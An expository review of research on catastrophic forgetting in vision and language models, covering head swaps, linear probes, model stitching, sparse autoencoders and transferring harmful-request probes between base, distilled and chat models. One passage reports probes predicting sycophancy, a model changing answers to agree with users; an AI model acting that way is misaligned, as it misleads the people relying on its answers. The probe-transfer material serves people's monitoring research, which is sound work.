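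The gap was similar in a shorter experiment, where a network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five. Its accuracy on the first five fell from about 85% to 64%, while probe accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. In an experiment closer to ordinary fine-tuning, the network first learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then indoor scenes, bird species and flowers. The old head's accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply, but the probe's fell much less. Davari and colleagues conclude that features often undergo "minimal forgetting" even when accuracy collapses.

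A new head doesn't always need much data. Davari and colleagues also built one from just five images per class, by averaging each class's feature vectors and assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average. On a network trained with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, this head scored 48.0% on the first task after the network had trained on all ten tasks.

### Classes missing from the fine-tuning data

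Fine-tuning data often cover only some of the classes a model needs. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Holistic Transfer*. In one of their examples, a wildlife camera at a new location may not photograph a rare species during its first months. A classifier fine-tuned on the animals seen so far gets better at recognising them in the new surroundings but worse at recognising the others. Such errors can be dangerous, since a classifier fine-tuned only on harmless plants may label similar-looking poisonous ones as harmless.

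Tu and colleagues described the damage as catastrophic forgetting and designed a training method to limit it. The method repeatedly trains copies of the model on different subsets of the available classes and averages their weight changes. Each copy becomes biased towards its subset, but all adapt to the new style of image, so averaging should cancel much of the bias and keep the adaptation.

Mai and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then asked what the damaged model had lost. They started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it in two separate experiments. One used 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-S, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes, and the other used 100 of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. They tested both models on every class.

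To judge the features without the head, they used a nearest-class-mean classifier, which scales each feature vector to length one and picks the class whose average vector is closest. They computed the averages from held-out labelled images of all classes, including those absent from fine-tuning. A user without such images could not build this classifier, so it is a diagnostic tool.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-S, original | ImageNet-S, fine-tuned | ImageNet-R, original | ImageNet-R, fine-tuned |
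|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, fine-tuning classes | 23.6 | 80.6 | 23.4 | 82.0 |
| Full model, absent classes | 23.4 | 5.3 | 24.2 | 1.7 |
| Nearest class mean, absent classes | 32.4 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Full model choosing only among absent classes | 29.6 | 55.2 | 24.6 | 37.9 |

The fall from about 23% to about 3% mentioned earlier matches the average of the two datasets, 23.8% to 3.5%. On ImageNet-S alone, accuracy on the classes absent from fine-tuning fell to 5.3%. But nearest-class-mean accuracy on those classes rose by 17 points, so fine-tuning had made the features better at separating them.

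This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning distorts features, but the two papers tested different changes. Kumar and colleagues tested mostly the same classes in a different style, while Mai and colleagues kept the style and tested classes absent from fine-tuning. In both analyses, a training step changes an image's features more if the image resembles the training images. A sketch of an absent class resembles the sketches used in training, so its features can benefit from the same adaptation.

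The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of feature quality. When a Vision Transformer replaced the ResNet-50, accuracy on the absent ImageNet-S classes fell only from 21.9% to 19.3%, yet nearest-class-mean accuracy rose by 19 points, about as much as with the ResNet.

### Which group, and which class within it

To locate the fault, Mai and colleagues split the model's prediction into two steps. Let s_c be the score of class c, and let U be the set of absent classes. The probability of an absent class c is

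p_c = [Σ_{u in U} exp(s_u) / Σ_{all k} exp(s_k)] × [exp(s_c) / Σ_{u in U} exp(s_u)]

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to the absent group, and the second is the probability of class c within that group.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on domestic cats, but not on tigers or leopards, is given a sketch of a tiger. It gives "tiger" a score of 4, "leopard" 3 and "tabby cat" 6. The two classes absent from fine-tuning together get only 16% of the probability, but "tiger" gets 73% of that share. The model predicts "tabby cat", even though it correctly ranks "tiger" above "leopard".

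In the last row of the table, the model can choose only among absent classes, which isolates the second factor. On ImageNet-S, accuracy in this setting rose from 29.6% to 55.2% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had become much better at telling absent classes apart, and its errors came from assigning their images to the wrong group.

The training gradient explains how this can happen. No fine-tuning image belongs to an absent class, so the error for that class is always −p_c, the negative of its predicted probability, and every step subtracts a multiple of the current image's features from the class's row in the head. A ResNet-50's features are never negative, so each subtraction lowers the class's score for every image or leaves it unchanged. The rows for absent classes lose multiples of the same feature vectors, so they move in similar directions. Their scores fall together, and their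 order changes little. Mai and colleagues observed this on ImageNet-S, where the scores of the correct class and its closest absent rival both fell during training while the gap between them persisted.

A single number can correct this kind of bias. Mai and colleagues added a constant γ to the score of every absent class before choosing the class with the highest score. In the tiger example, γ = 3 raises the score for "tiger" to 7, above the 6 for "tabby cat".

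γ is hard to choose without images of the absent classes, so Mai and colleagues tried two methods. The first measures the average gap between the two groups' scores on the fine-tuning images, leaving out each image's correct class. The second hides some of the fine-tuning classes, fine-tunes on the rest and picks the γ that balances accuracy between the hidden classes and the others. For comparison, they also picked the best γ using the test data. The next table adds two benchmarks: eight varied datasets from the VTAB collection, classified with CLIP, and Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles.

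| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R and -S: absent | ImageNet-R and -S: fine-tuning | VTAB: absent | VTAB: fine-tuning | Office-Home: absent | Office-Home: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.8 | 23.5 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.5 | 81.3 | 39.1 | 86.4 | 22.4 | 88.3 |
| γ from the score gap | 30.5 | 80.3 | 48.2 | 85.3 | 44.9 | 87.7 |
| γ from hidden classes | 54.0 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 47.1 | 63.1 | 82.3 |
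| γ from the test data | 47.6 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 75.6 | 66.9 | 79.1 |
| Method of Tu and colleagues | 23.1 | 62.1 | 43.5 | 83.9 | 66.6 | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 69.8 | 72.4 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 81.2 |

With the best γ, accuracy on the absent classes is higher than the original model's on all three benchmarks, but accuracy on the fine-tuning classes falls by 8 to 11 points. Neither practical method is reliable. The score gap corrects too little on Office-Home, where accuracy on the absent classes stays 20 points below the original model's. Hiding classes corrects too much on VTAB, where accuracy on the fine-tuning classes drops to 47.1%, lower than before fine-tuning.

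Tu and colleagues recommended freezing the head, which would prevent its rows from drifting. But Mai and colleagues found that freezing it harmed the features. On Office-Home, nearest-class-mean accuracy on the absent classes was 73.7% before fine-tuning, 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5% after fine-tuning with a frozen head. They suggest that training always pushes down the scores for the absent classes, and that if the head cannot change, the backbone has to lower them by changing the features.

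### Where the features did get worse

The improvement in features depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Mai and colleagues compared six optimisers on Office-Home. They varied γ over its whole range, plotted accuracy on the absent classes against accuracy on the fine-tuning classes, and measured the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on any one choice of γ. With stochastic gradient descent, fine-tuning increased the area at learning rates from a hundredth to ten times the default. Adam and similar optimisers, which adapt the step size for each weight, did noticeably worse when the learning rate or weight decay was too large, but matched stochastic gradient descent at small enough values. Many practitioners fine-tune transformers with Adam or a variant, so they cannot assume that a single bias will repair their models.

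Some datasets were exceptions even with gradient descent. On a VTAB dataset with 102 kinds of flower, nearest-class-mean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.5% for the absent classes and from 88.1% to 77.8% for the fine-tuning classes. The dataset had only ten training images per class, so overfitting may have damaged the features for both groups. The gains were smaller when the fine-tuning classes were few or all of one kind, such as dogs.

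Wildlife cameras, the case that motivated Tu and colleagues, were another exception. Accuracy on the absent species fell from 25.9% to 0.6%, and this time it also fell when the model chose only among those species, from 33.9% to 27.3%. Nearest-class-mean accuracy hardly changed. The training images came from an earlier period than the test images, and adapting to them apparently helped little with the later ones. Mai and colleagues attribute the result to seasonal changes and animal migration.

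### Forgetting with unchanged features

A model can lose accuracy on its old classes even when its backbone is frozen and the backbone's features don't change. Islam (2026) measured this in *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, which tests whether a coding agent can add classes to an object detector by writing the head's weights directly. The detector uses a frozen DINOv3 backbone. A decoder turns the backbone's output into 200 candidate objects per image, each with its own feature vector. A linear head then scores each candidate for COCO's 80 classes and for "no object".

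For comparison with the agent, Islam trained heads by gradient descent to recognise ten similar-looking new classes, such as gulls and terns, from five images of each. Adding a linear probe's new rows to the detector lowered its mean average precision on the COCO classes by an average of 42.7 points. The backbone and decoder had not changed, so every COCO image still produced the same feature vectors. Fine-tuning the decoder as well lowered precision by 49.1 points, only slightly more.

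The new rows had trained without COCO images, so training had not penalized them for scoring highly on COCO objects. Islam also tried freezing the 80 old rows and the "no object" row, training only the new rows and choosing settings that protected COCO performance, which then fell by 0.1 points. By Davari and colleagues' definition, representation forgetting is exactly zero for the linear probe, even though the detector had become almost useless for its original task.

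### A new head after complete collapse

Trivedi and Melwani (2026) argue in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* that forgetting is mostly a failure to read features that are still there. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task was 0.548 after training on it and 0.000 after the tenth task. They then froze the backbone and trained a new linear head on the first task's images, which raised accuracy to 0.415, or 76% of the original.

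Part of this recovery may come from narrowing the choice of classes, because a head trained only on the first task's images chooses among just ten. Guessing among ten classes would give an accuracy of 0.1, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the network was choosing among all 100 and always picked a later one. The network may have had the same group bias that Mai and colleagues corrected with one number, but Trivedi and Melwani did not test the old head with its choices restricted to the first ten classes.

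The paper's figures are also inconsistent. One table gives the first task's original accuracy as 0.548 and another gives it as 0.630. The second figure would make the recovery 66%. A probe on the same final features scored 0.468, better than the new head's 0.415, although both are linear heads on a frozen backbone. The two heads were presumably trained differently, so a recovery figure depends on how the head is trained as well as on the features.

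### What a probe could do before the task

A probe may succeed even if the network has retained nothing from its training on the old task. The probe trains on the old task's labels, so it may be learning the task afresh from features that would suit many tasks. A backbone never trained on that task might support nearly the same accuracy.

Some of the results above suggest this. In an online version of the CIFAR-100 experiment, where the network makes a single pass over the data, Davari and colleagues found that accuracy on the first task was 18.6% just after the network had learned it, while a new head reached 39.8% after all ten tasks. Trivedi and Melwani found that a probe on one of the first layers of their final network scored 0.669, above the whole network's original 0.548. A probe that beats the original model must be using something other than what the model had learned to do.

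Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) therefore added an earlier reference point in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They measured probe accuracy on a task before the network had trained on it, just after, and again after later tasks. Relative forgetting is the share of the gain that disappears:

rF = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

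Suppose a probe scores 70% before a task, 85% after it and 72% some tasks later. It has lost 13 of the 15 points it gained from the task, so relative forgetting is 87%. The task's own head starts at chance, say 20%, reaches 85% and falls back to 25%. It has lost 60 of the 65 points it gained, so relative forgetting is 92%. The features seem more robust than the head when forgetting is measured in absolute points, mainly because the task improved the probe's score less to begin with.

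Hess and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 19 tasks, each with five classes from MiniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Except for the first few tasks, both the heads and the probes lost almost all the accuracy they had gained. Results with a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a probe followed the same trends.

The first task needs a different comparison because the network has only random weights before it. Probe accuracy on the early tasks also remained well above its starting level. To find out why, Hess and colleagues trained a second network for each of the first nine tasks, using the same sequence without that task. Just after a task, the network that had trained on it led the other by between 12 and 23 points in probe accuracy on that task. By the end of the sequence, the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. For the first task,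 it had shrunk from 23.4 points to 0.1. A network that had never seen the first task supported a new head for it just as well, so the other tasks also taught the information that looked like memory of the first.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) repeats the pre-task comparison on CIFAR-100. In five training runs, probe accuracy on a task from the middle of the sequence soon fell back to its level before the network had learned the task. New heads also correctly classified many training images that a network usually gets right only if it has trained on them, such as unusual or mislabelled ones, even on backbones from other stages of the sequence. Kozal and colleagues take this as a warning that the images memorised in ordinary training may not be the ones memorised in a sequence of tasks. Another possible explanation is that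 the new heads memorised the images themselves, since they had trained on them.

*Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (Gu, Shim and Shkurti, 2023) describes a plausible mechanism for the loss. Under plain fine-tuning, the data's variation along the feature directions that separate old classes shrinks until almost none is left.

Pre-training did not prevent the loss. Hess and colleagues repeated their experiment with a backbone pre-trained on all of ImageNet, which includes the MiniImageNet classes. Its features suited the tasks well at first, but training on five classes at a time quickly eroded this advantage. Hess and colleagues suggest that the network lost these features, even though they were useful for every task, because no single five-class task could teach them again.

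A probe can also have low accuracy because the network never learned some useful features. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split datasets at random into four parts and trained a network on one part after another. They saved a copy of the backbone after each part and trained a probe on the features of all the copies together, so no learned features could be lost. This probe still did worse than a probe on a network that trained at each stage on all the data so far. Some useful features apparently form only when the network sees the data together. Comparing a sequentially trained network with one trained on all the data at once therefore overstates forgetting, because the first network never had some of the features it seems to have lost.

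### Which recoveries count as memory

The 64.8% that Davari and colleagues recovered on the first CIFAR-100 task still correctly measures how useful the features are for that task. But it is weak evidence that the network remembered the task, since the nine similar tasks that followed could have taught much the same features. Hess and colleagues found the same general trends on CIFAR-100 as on MiniImageNet, though with smaller effects. The two-task experiment on CIFAR-10 has the same weakness because it lacks a baseline network trained only on the second five classes.

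Memory is a more likely explanation for their ImageNet sequence. The later scene, bird and flower datasets had only about 13,400 images in 369 classes, which could hardly have taught the network to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes. However, Davari and colleagues did not check this by training a network on those three datasets alone.

The recovery from 0 to 0.415 does not yet pass this test, because Trivedi and Melwani did not probe an untrained backbone or a network that had skipped the first task. Hess and colleagues' results for early tasks suggest that a network that had skipped the first task might have scored about as well.

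Of Mai and colleagues' two main results, bias correction is much harder to explain without memory of the absent classes. Their nearest-class-mean classifier used labelled images of those classes, so generic features might explain its success. A full control would require pre-training a new network without those classes, then fine-tuning it in the same way. With bias correction, the fine-tuned model used the classifier rows from pre-training, changed only by fine-tuning on other classes. When it chose among only the 500 absent ImageNet-S classes, it was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. No head had been trained on labelled sketches of those classes, and a single γ cannot encode 500 classes. The knowledge of the absent classes must have come from pre-training, and the features must still have fitted the old rows.

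Pre-trained knowledge survived in this experiment but eroded quickly in the one by Hess and colleagues, perhaps because the training conditions were very different. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned once on 100 or 500 classes using gradient descent, whereas Hess and colleagues fine-tuned 19 times in a row on five classes each time, using AdamW, a variant of Adam. Mai and colleagues had also found smaller gains with few classes, and damage from Adam when its settings were too aggressive.

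## Whether features have moved or been erased

A head swap can fail even when fine-tuning has only rotated the features, and a retrained head can succeed by relearning the old task from its labels. An experimenter can avoid most of both problems by aligning the two feature spaces with a linear map and then applying the old head unchanged.

### Fitting the map

To test for forgetting, the map has to turn fine-tuned features back into original ones, the opposite direction to the task matrices of O'Brien and colleagues. Using images from the old task, the experimenter finds the matrix M and the vector c that minimise

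Σ ‖M f₁(x) + c − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original backbone and f₁ the fine-tuned one. If both sets of features average zero, c is zero and the solution is M = (Σ z₀z₁ᵀ)(Σ z₁z₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with z₀ = f₀(x) and z₁ = f₁(x). The old head then classifies new images from M f₁(x) + c.

In the earlier toy example, the original backbone mapped cats to (1, 0) and dogs to (0, 1). If fine-tuning swaps them, a matrix that exchanges the coordinates undoes the change, and the old head classifies them correctly again. If fine-tuning sends cats and dogs to the same point, any matrix will still map them to a single point. Least squares makes that point the average, (0.5, 0.5), where the old head gives "cat" and "dog" equal scores.

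If the old head works on the fine-tuned features after a linear map is applied, those features still contain, in linear form, the information the head relies on. Failure is harder to interpret. The information may be gone, or it may survive in a form from which no linear map can recover it. The experimenter may also have fitted the map on too few images, or the map may reproduce the strongest directions well but not a weaker one that the head depends on.

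The map must be fitted to the original features, not to the class labels. The old head computes (W₀M) f₁(x) plus a constant on mapped features. If the rows of W₀ are linearly independent, some M makes W₀M equal to any matrix of the same size, so a map trained on labels is just a new linear probe. Fitting to features reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because if the original backbone learned from the old task's labels, its features already group the old classes, and the map can pick up class information from them indirectly. Fitting a map from a backbone that never trained on the old task would show how much of a recovery can occur without any memory of that task.

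### Stitching two networks together

The same idea works in the middle of a network, where researchers call it stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, replaced the lower layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, with those of other networks. When they joined the parts directly, accuracy was below 1%. They then inserted one linear layer at the join and trained only that layer on ImageNet labels. The table gives the accuracy of the combined networks on ImageNet, where AlexNet itself scored 57%. Places is a dataset of scenes.

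| Join after convolutional layer | Lower layers from ImageNet (%) | Lower layers from Places (%) | Lower layers from both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| 3 | 54 | 50 | 53 |
| 4 | 54 | 46 | 51 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 48 |

The early layers are nearly interchangeable, even between networks trained for different tasks. By the fifth layer, the network trained on scenes has lost, or never learned, much of what AlexNet's upper layers need.

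Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a general measurement called the "stitching penalty", which is the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had penalties of at most 3 percentage points. The penalty can be negative, because lower layers trained on more data sometimes improve a weaker network.

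A stitch that is too powerful could build good features from any input. To test for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to trained upper layers. The penalty was high, especially when the join was late in the network, so a linear stitch could not replace trained lower layers. Retraining all the upper layers, instead of training only a stitch, might not distinguish trained lower layers from random ones.

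### High accuracy without matching features

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a problem when they joined layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network to every block of every other. The output of a late layer in one network could be fed into another network at almost any earlier point, with accuracies near 90%, although they had expected each layer to fit only one or two counterparts.

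They offered two explanations. Late layers have already separated the ten classes, so the stitch may only have to pass on the class in a form the receiving layers can use. Or the stitch may produce features that are unlike any the receiving network normally computes but happen to trigger the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitched features were from the expected ones. The distances were usually larger than for stitches trained to reproduce the expected features, but not by enough to settle the question.

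In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal features on CIFAR-10 from its features on unrelated images. When they trained a stitch on class labels, the detector could usually separate the stitched features from normal ones, often perfectly, even though the combined network classified well. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself. The stitch started as a map that changed nothing, and training moved it away from that map because doing so improved accuracy.

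Stitches fitted by least squares behaved better, producing features that the detector flagged as abnormal only when accuracy was low. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether each layer matched itself better than it matched any other layer in the same network. Least-squares stitches passed for every layer, while label-trained ones passed for 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small Vision Transformer. Between networks with different starting weights, least squares identified the corresponding layer 66% of the time for ResNets, against 35% for label-trained stitches. Both did badly for the transformers, at 12% and 10% respectively.

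High accuracy from a label-trained stitch is therefore weak evidence that two layers hold the same features, though low accuracy is still good evidence that they are incompatible, because the stitch was trained directly on the task. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of incompatibility when the stitch is instead fitted by least squares to reproduce features. Hernandez and colleagues got poor accuracy from stitches trained this way, and they suggest that the training doesn't account for which directions matter for the task.

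### Following individual features

An accuracy figure combines the effects of many features, so Filus and colleagues tracked features individually with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that convert a feature vector into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstruct the vector from that list. In this study, the lists were twice as long as the feature vectors, with about ten nonzero entries per image. Because only a few entries can be nonzero at once, each tends to respond to one recurring pattern. One entry responded to penguins, and another to brown, furry objects.

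Filus and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the network's features just after it had learned a task, then froze the autoencoder. After the network had trained on something else, they ran the old task's images through it again and gave the autoencoder the new features, first as they were and then after a linear map like the one above. They counted an entry as active if it exceeded its average training value on at least 5% of the images. An entry that was active at the start could have five outcomes:

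| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Retained | The new features still activate the entry |
| Seemingly deleted | The new features no longer activate it |
| Recovered | It becomes active again after the linear map |
| Decodable | The map does not reactivate it, but a classifier trained on the new features can partly predict it |
| Lost | Neither the map nor the classifier finds it |

The last three outcomes divide up the entries that seem deleted.

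A ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-10 in two halves of five classes, 40 classes from Tiny ImageNet in two halves of 20, or all of Tiny ImageNet in ten tasks of 20 classes. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the first half of CIFAR-10 fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. The linear map restored most of what the old probes had lost and reactivated many of the entries that seemed deleted. Recovery was most complete with Learning without Forgetting, which discourages changes in the old head's outputs. On the 40-class task, it left almost no entry that still seemed deleted after the map. Over ten tasks, the map recovered somewhat less as more tasks followed under plain fine-tuning, but almost the same amount under Learning without Forgetting.

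A small non-linear network did no better than the linear map and was often slightly worse, so the part of the change that either could undo was mostly linear. The rest may be real loss or a more complicated distortion.

No entry met the definition of "lost", but the definition is very strict. It requires an F1 score of exactly zero, and one correct detection is enough to raise the score above that. One entry with an F1 of 0.28 counted as decodable. The autoencoders are also imperfect, since Filus and colleagues accepted any that reproduced more than 60% of the variation in the features. A pattern in the variation that an autoencoder doesn't reproduce could disappear without affecting any entry.

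Methods that preserve accuracy better do not always preserve features better. Accuracy on the first half of CIFAR-10 fell 26 points with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, but only 8 points with a method that replays stored images. Yet the entries that seemed deleted were easier to decode under Elastic Weight Consolidation than under replay. Replaying images apparently kept the old classes distinct while rearranging the finer patterns within them.

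### A theory of linear shift

Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, asked how large the error of the best linear map can become as a network learns more tasks. For layer k, they define the "representation discrepancy" as

D_k = min_T max_x ‖h_k(x) − T h′_k(x)‖

Here h_k(x) is the layer's output just after the old task, h′_k(x) is its output after later tasks, and x is any input from the old task. The matrix T realigns the features, and D_k is the largest error on any old input under the best T. If D_k is small, a linear probe on the new features can do nearly as well as one on the old features.

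Their main theorem, for networks with ReLU activations, is

D_k ≤ μ c R_k · (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

R_k is the length of the longest old feature vector in layer k. ω is the largest distance that any input's features have moved in the layer below, divided by the length of the longest old vector there. μ and c are both at least 1 and describe how much the network's weights and ReLUs shrink its signals. The proof assumes that some matrix turns each layer's new weights into its old ones, which is true whenever the new weights form an invertible square matrix. Even under this assumption, D_k can be large because the layer's inputs have changed too.

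When ω is small, the last factor is close to ω, so a small movement in one layer leaves only a small error in the next after realignment. The factor reaches 1 at ω = 1, peaks at 1.21 when ω is about 2.4, and then falls towards 1. (The paper gives a peak of 1.35, but the formula's maximum is 1.21.) If ω grows steadily with the number of tasks, the bound has a "forgetting phase" followed by a "saturation phase".

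The bound gives very little information in its saturation phase, however. A matrix of zeros sends every new vector to the origin, which gives a worst error of exactly R_k. The best map does at least that well, so D_k never exceeds R_k, whatever the network has learned. Since μ and c are at least 1, the theorem adds nothing to this once ω reaches 1, so it is mainly informative about features that have moved only a little.

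The paper's experiments provide better evidence for a plateau. Kim and colleagues trained ResNets on 50 small tasks in a row and measured how much probe accuracy on the first task had fallen. The drop grew over roughly the next ten tasks and then levelled off. It was larger and came sooner in later layers, and wider networks took longer to reach the plateau.

### Old probes on new language models

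Developers often release several language models trained from the same base. Someone who has trained a probe on the base to detect harmful requests would like to keep using it on the successors. Reusing the probe is a practical version of the head swap, with the original head on a fine-tuned backbone and no map in between.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tried it with four base models. For each, he used the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger model, R1. The probes' input was the activations of one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of a prompt. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?"

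The table gives the AUC, which is the share of unsafe-safe prompt pairs in which the probe scores the unsafe prompt higher. Guessing gives 0.5. A model's "safety direction" runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and "rotation" is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
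|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The safety direction rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the unchanged probes worked about as well as before. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

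A fixed probe can still separate two classes after a rotation because its score, w · x + b, depends only on the part of x that lies along w. If the classes form equal round clouds and the line between their centres turns away from w by an angle θ, the distance between the centres along w is multiplied by cos θ. A 30-degree turn leaves 87% of it. AUC falls by a smaller proportion, because it equals Φ(d/√2), where d is that distance in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09, and 87% of that gives an AUC of 0.90. The two-class rotation example for head swaps behaved the same way.

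On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, slightly more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, which cannot affect its score. However, the uncertainty is large, and the chat models showed no consistent difference. The successors' classes were also a little easier to separate, which would offset some of the loss.

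AUC measures only the ranking of prompts, so it doesn't change when all scores rise together. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. AUC changed by no more than 0.042. The direction still ranked prompts about as well, but anyone using the probe as a filter would have to reset the threshold.

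A classifier given only the text of the prompts, as short runs of characters, scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, while the probes on the base models scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The margin for Llama was only 0.03. Part of what survived distillation may therefore be a representation of alarming language, which general training on text would probably preserve anyway.

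Models trained by reinforcement learning alone changed too little to test the probes. In a preliminary run, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after such training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Any probe would still work after so small a change, so Tsatsos draws no general conclusion about reinforcement learning from these few models.

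### When a closer fit transfers worse

Moving a probe between two models requires a map if neither model descends from the other. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six language models from four families, none a successor of another. They fitted each map on 600 unlabelled ordinary sentences, then tested the moved probes on harmful requests, true and false statements, and the difficulty of mathematics problems.

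One of their maps could only rotate the features and, when the models differed in width, discard dimensions. The others could also stretch and shrink directions, and some were non-linear. These more flexible maps matched the second model's features on the sentences more closely, with an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.60 for the rotation. But probes moved with the flexible maps had a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The rotation still had the higher AUC with 20,000 sentences.

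Uneven shrinkage explains much of this. Ridge regression, one of the flexible maps, is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. It multiplies the least-squares weights along each direction by v/(v + λ), where v is the sentences' variance in that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. The strongest quarter of directions held 97% of the variance in ordinary sentences, but about 40% of the mathematics probe's weight, measured by squared length, lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest, which distorted the direction that the probe needed. A rotation applies the same scaling to every direction it keeps.

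The same problem can affect the forgetting test. A map can reproduce the old features closely on average and still lose a weak direction that the old head used. Accuracy after mapping is then poor because of the fit, not because the backbone lost that direction. Comparing the result with that of a pure rotation, or fitting the map on images from the old task, reduces this risk.

Some moved probes failed for reasons unrelated to features. Alpman and Altun moved probes that predict sycophancy, defined here as a model changing its answer to agree with the user. For one kind of probe, AUC was 0.82 for probes trained on the receiving model and 0.62 for moved ones. Part of this gap arose because the two models are sycophantic on different prompts, so even a perfectly moved probe would predict the behaviour of the model it came from.

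Sparse autoencoders do not always transfer either, even from a base model to its own chat version. Tsatsos summarises two studies of this. Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse in three other model families, and that familiar features responded in different patterns. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole activation vector, so it is a much stricter test than a probe that reads one direction.

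### Abilities hidden behind a small change

Fine-tuning can also leave an ability in place and add something that hides it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using tasks simple enough that they knew what the model had to compute. In some experiments they used Tracr, a tool that converts a program into transformer weights. In others they trained a small transformer on strings of letters generated by a random grammar.

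In the main experiment, the model first learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. Depending on the run, that letter was a in 50%, 90% or 99.9% of the examples, and b in 30%, 10% or 0.1%. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b. In some runs they used only strings with exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one.

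A model that had rarely counted b in pre-training took this shortcut. It did well on b only when the pattern held, and its accuracy at counting a collapsed. Yet when the model was fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve performance on a, largely restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper". Linear probes on the intermediate layers could still recover the number of a's. Probe accuracy fell only when they fine-tuned a model that had rarely counted b at the higher of their two learning rates.

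They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. Models that had often counted b in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely counted it took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b but never a took 4,500 steps, and learned the task only with the higher learning rate. Without this control, quick relearning could simply mean that the task is easy.

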